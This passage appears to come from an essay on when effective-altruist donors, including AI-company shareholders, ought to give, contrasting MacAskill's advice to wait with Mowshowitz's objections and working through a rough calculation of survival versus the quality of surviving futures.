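Rapid spending can also do damage. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes how, in the months before FTX collapsed in 2022, people worried that some applicants for effective altruist grants were only pretending to care about the cause. Waiting won't necessarily prevent this, because a foundation that spends nearly everything during a short intelligence explosion will face the same problem with more money and less time to check applicants. One suggestion in the discussion was to have applicants first show some useful work on the problem that others weren't doing.

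Another proposal was that charities should disclose how much they receive from people with large AI holdings, or cap the share of their budgets that comes from such donors. A group that evaluates AI companies will find it harder to criticise them if it depends on their shareholders for funding. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have dealt with part of this problem as donors. In 2025 they moved their stake in Anthropic into a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to their spokesperson. For some watchdog groups, a modest gift from an outsider may be worth more than a large one from an Anthropic employee, and the coming wave of donations from AI shareholders won't replace it.

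Our engineer can give before most Anthropic employees are free to sell their shares, and her savings are too small to use up the best opportunities. MacAskill's advice to wait was not aimed mainly at people like her, so the two sides probably agree about her savings.

### Will the best opportunities have gone?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the advice is wrong for large donors too. In a passage quoted in the comments on Carol N's post, he called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time the money has grown, either people will have died or lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. In each case, the moments when money could do the most will have passed. He doesn't object to hedging between possible futures or saving for one's own use, but he thinks investing in AI to give later is a bad bet that may also speed up the danger.

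His argument leaves out a possibility that MacAskill takes seriously, in which people survive and stay in control but the future could still turn out far better or worse. Carol N explained this in reply, although she disagrees with MacAskill about spending. MacAskill believes that the futures in which people survive differ so much in value that aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction.

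Whether to prioritize survival or the quality of surviving futures depends partly on how good those futures already are. As a rough calculation, suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is only a tenth as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.1% of the best future's value, while raising the average quality of surviving futures by one point adds 0.8%. If the average surviving future is already 90% as good as the best, raising survival by one point adds 0.9% and raising quality by one point still adds 0.8%, but quality can rise by only 10 more points.

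A donor who accepts the first set of numbers will worry less that a catastrophe might make her savings useless. But she should save only if she will have at least as much influence over the quality of the future during the explosion as she has now. Carol N suggests that it might be clearer by then how to steer events. Yet she could lose her influence if a small group seized power early in the explosion and shut everyone else out, a risk described in Davidson's own research on AI-enabled coups. A donor who shares MacAskill's view of the future therefore still has good reason to fund protection against such a group now.

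Some protection against catastrophe can't wait either. Denkenberger, the commenter who quoted Mowshowitz, thought MacAskill had hardly discussed risk in the podcast. His examples of such work were growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wanted both done well before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches. A crop trial takes at least one growing season, and a donor with ten times as much money in 2029 couldn't shorten it.
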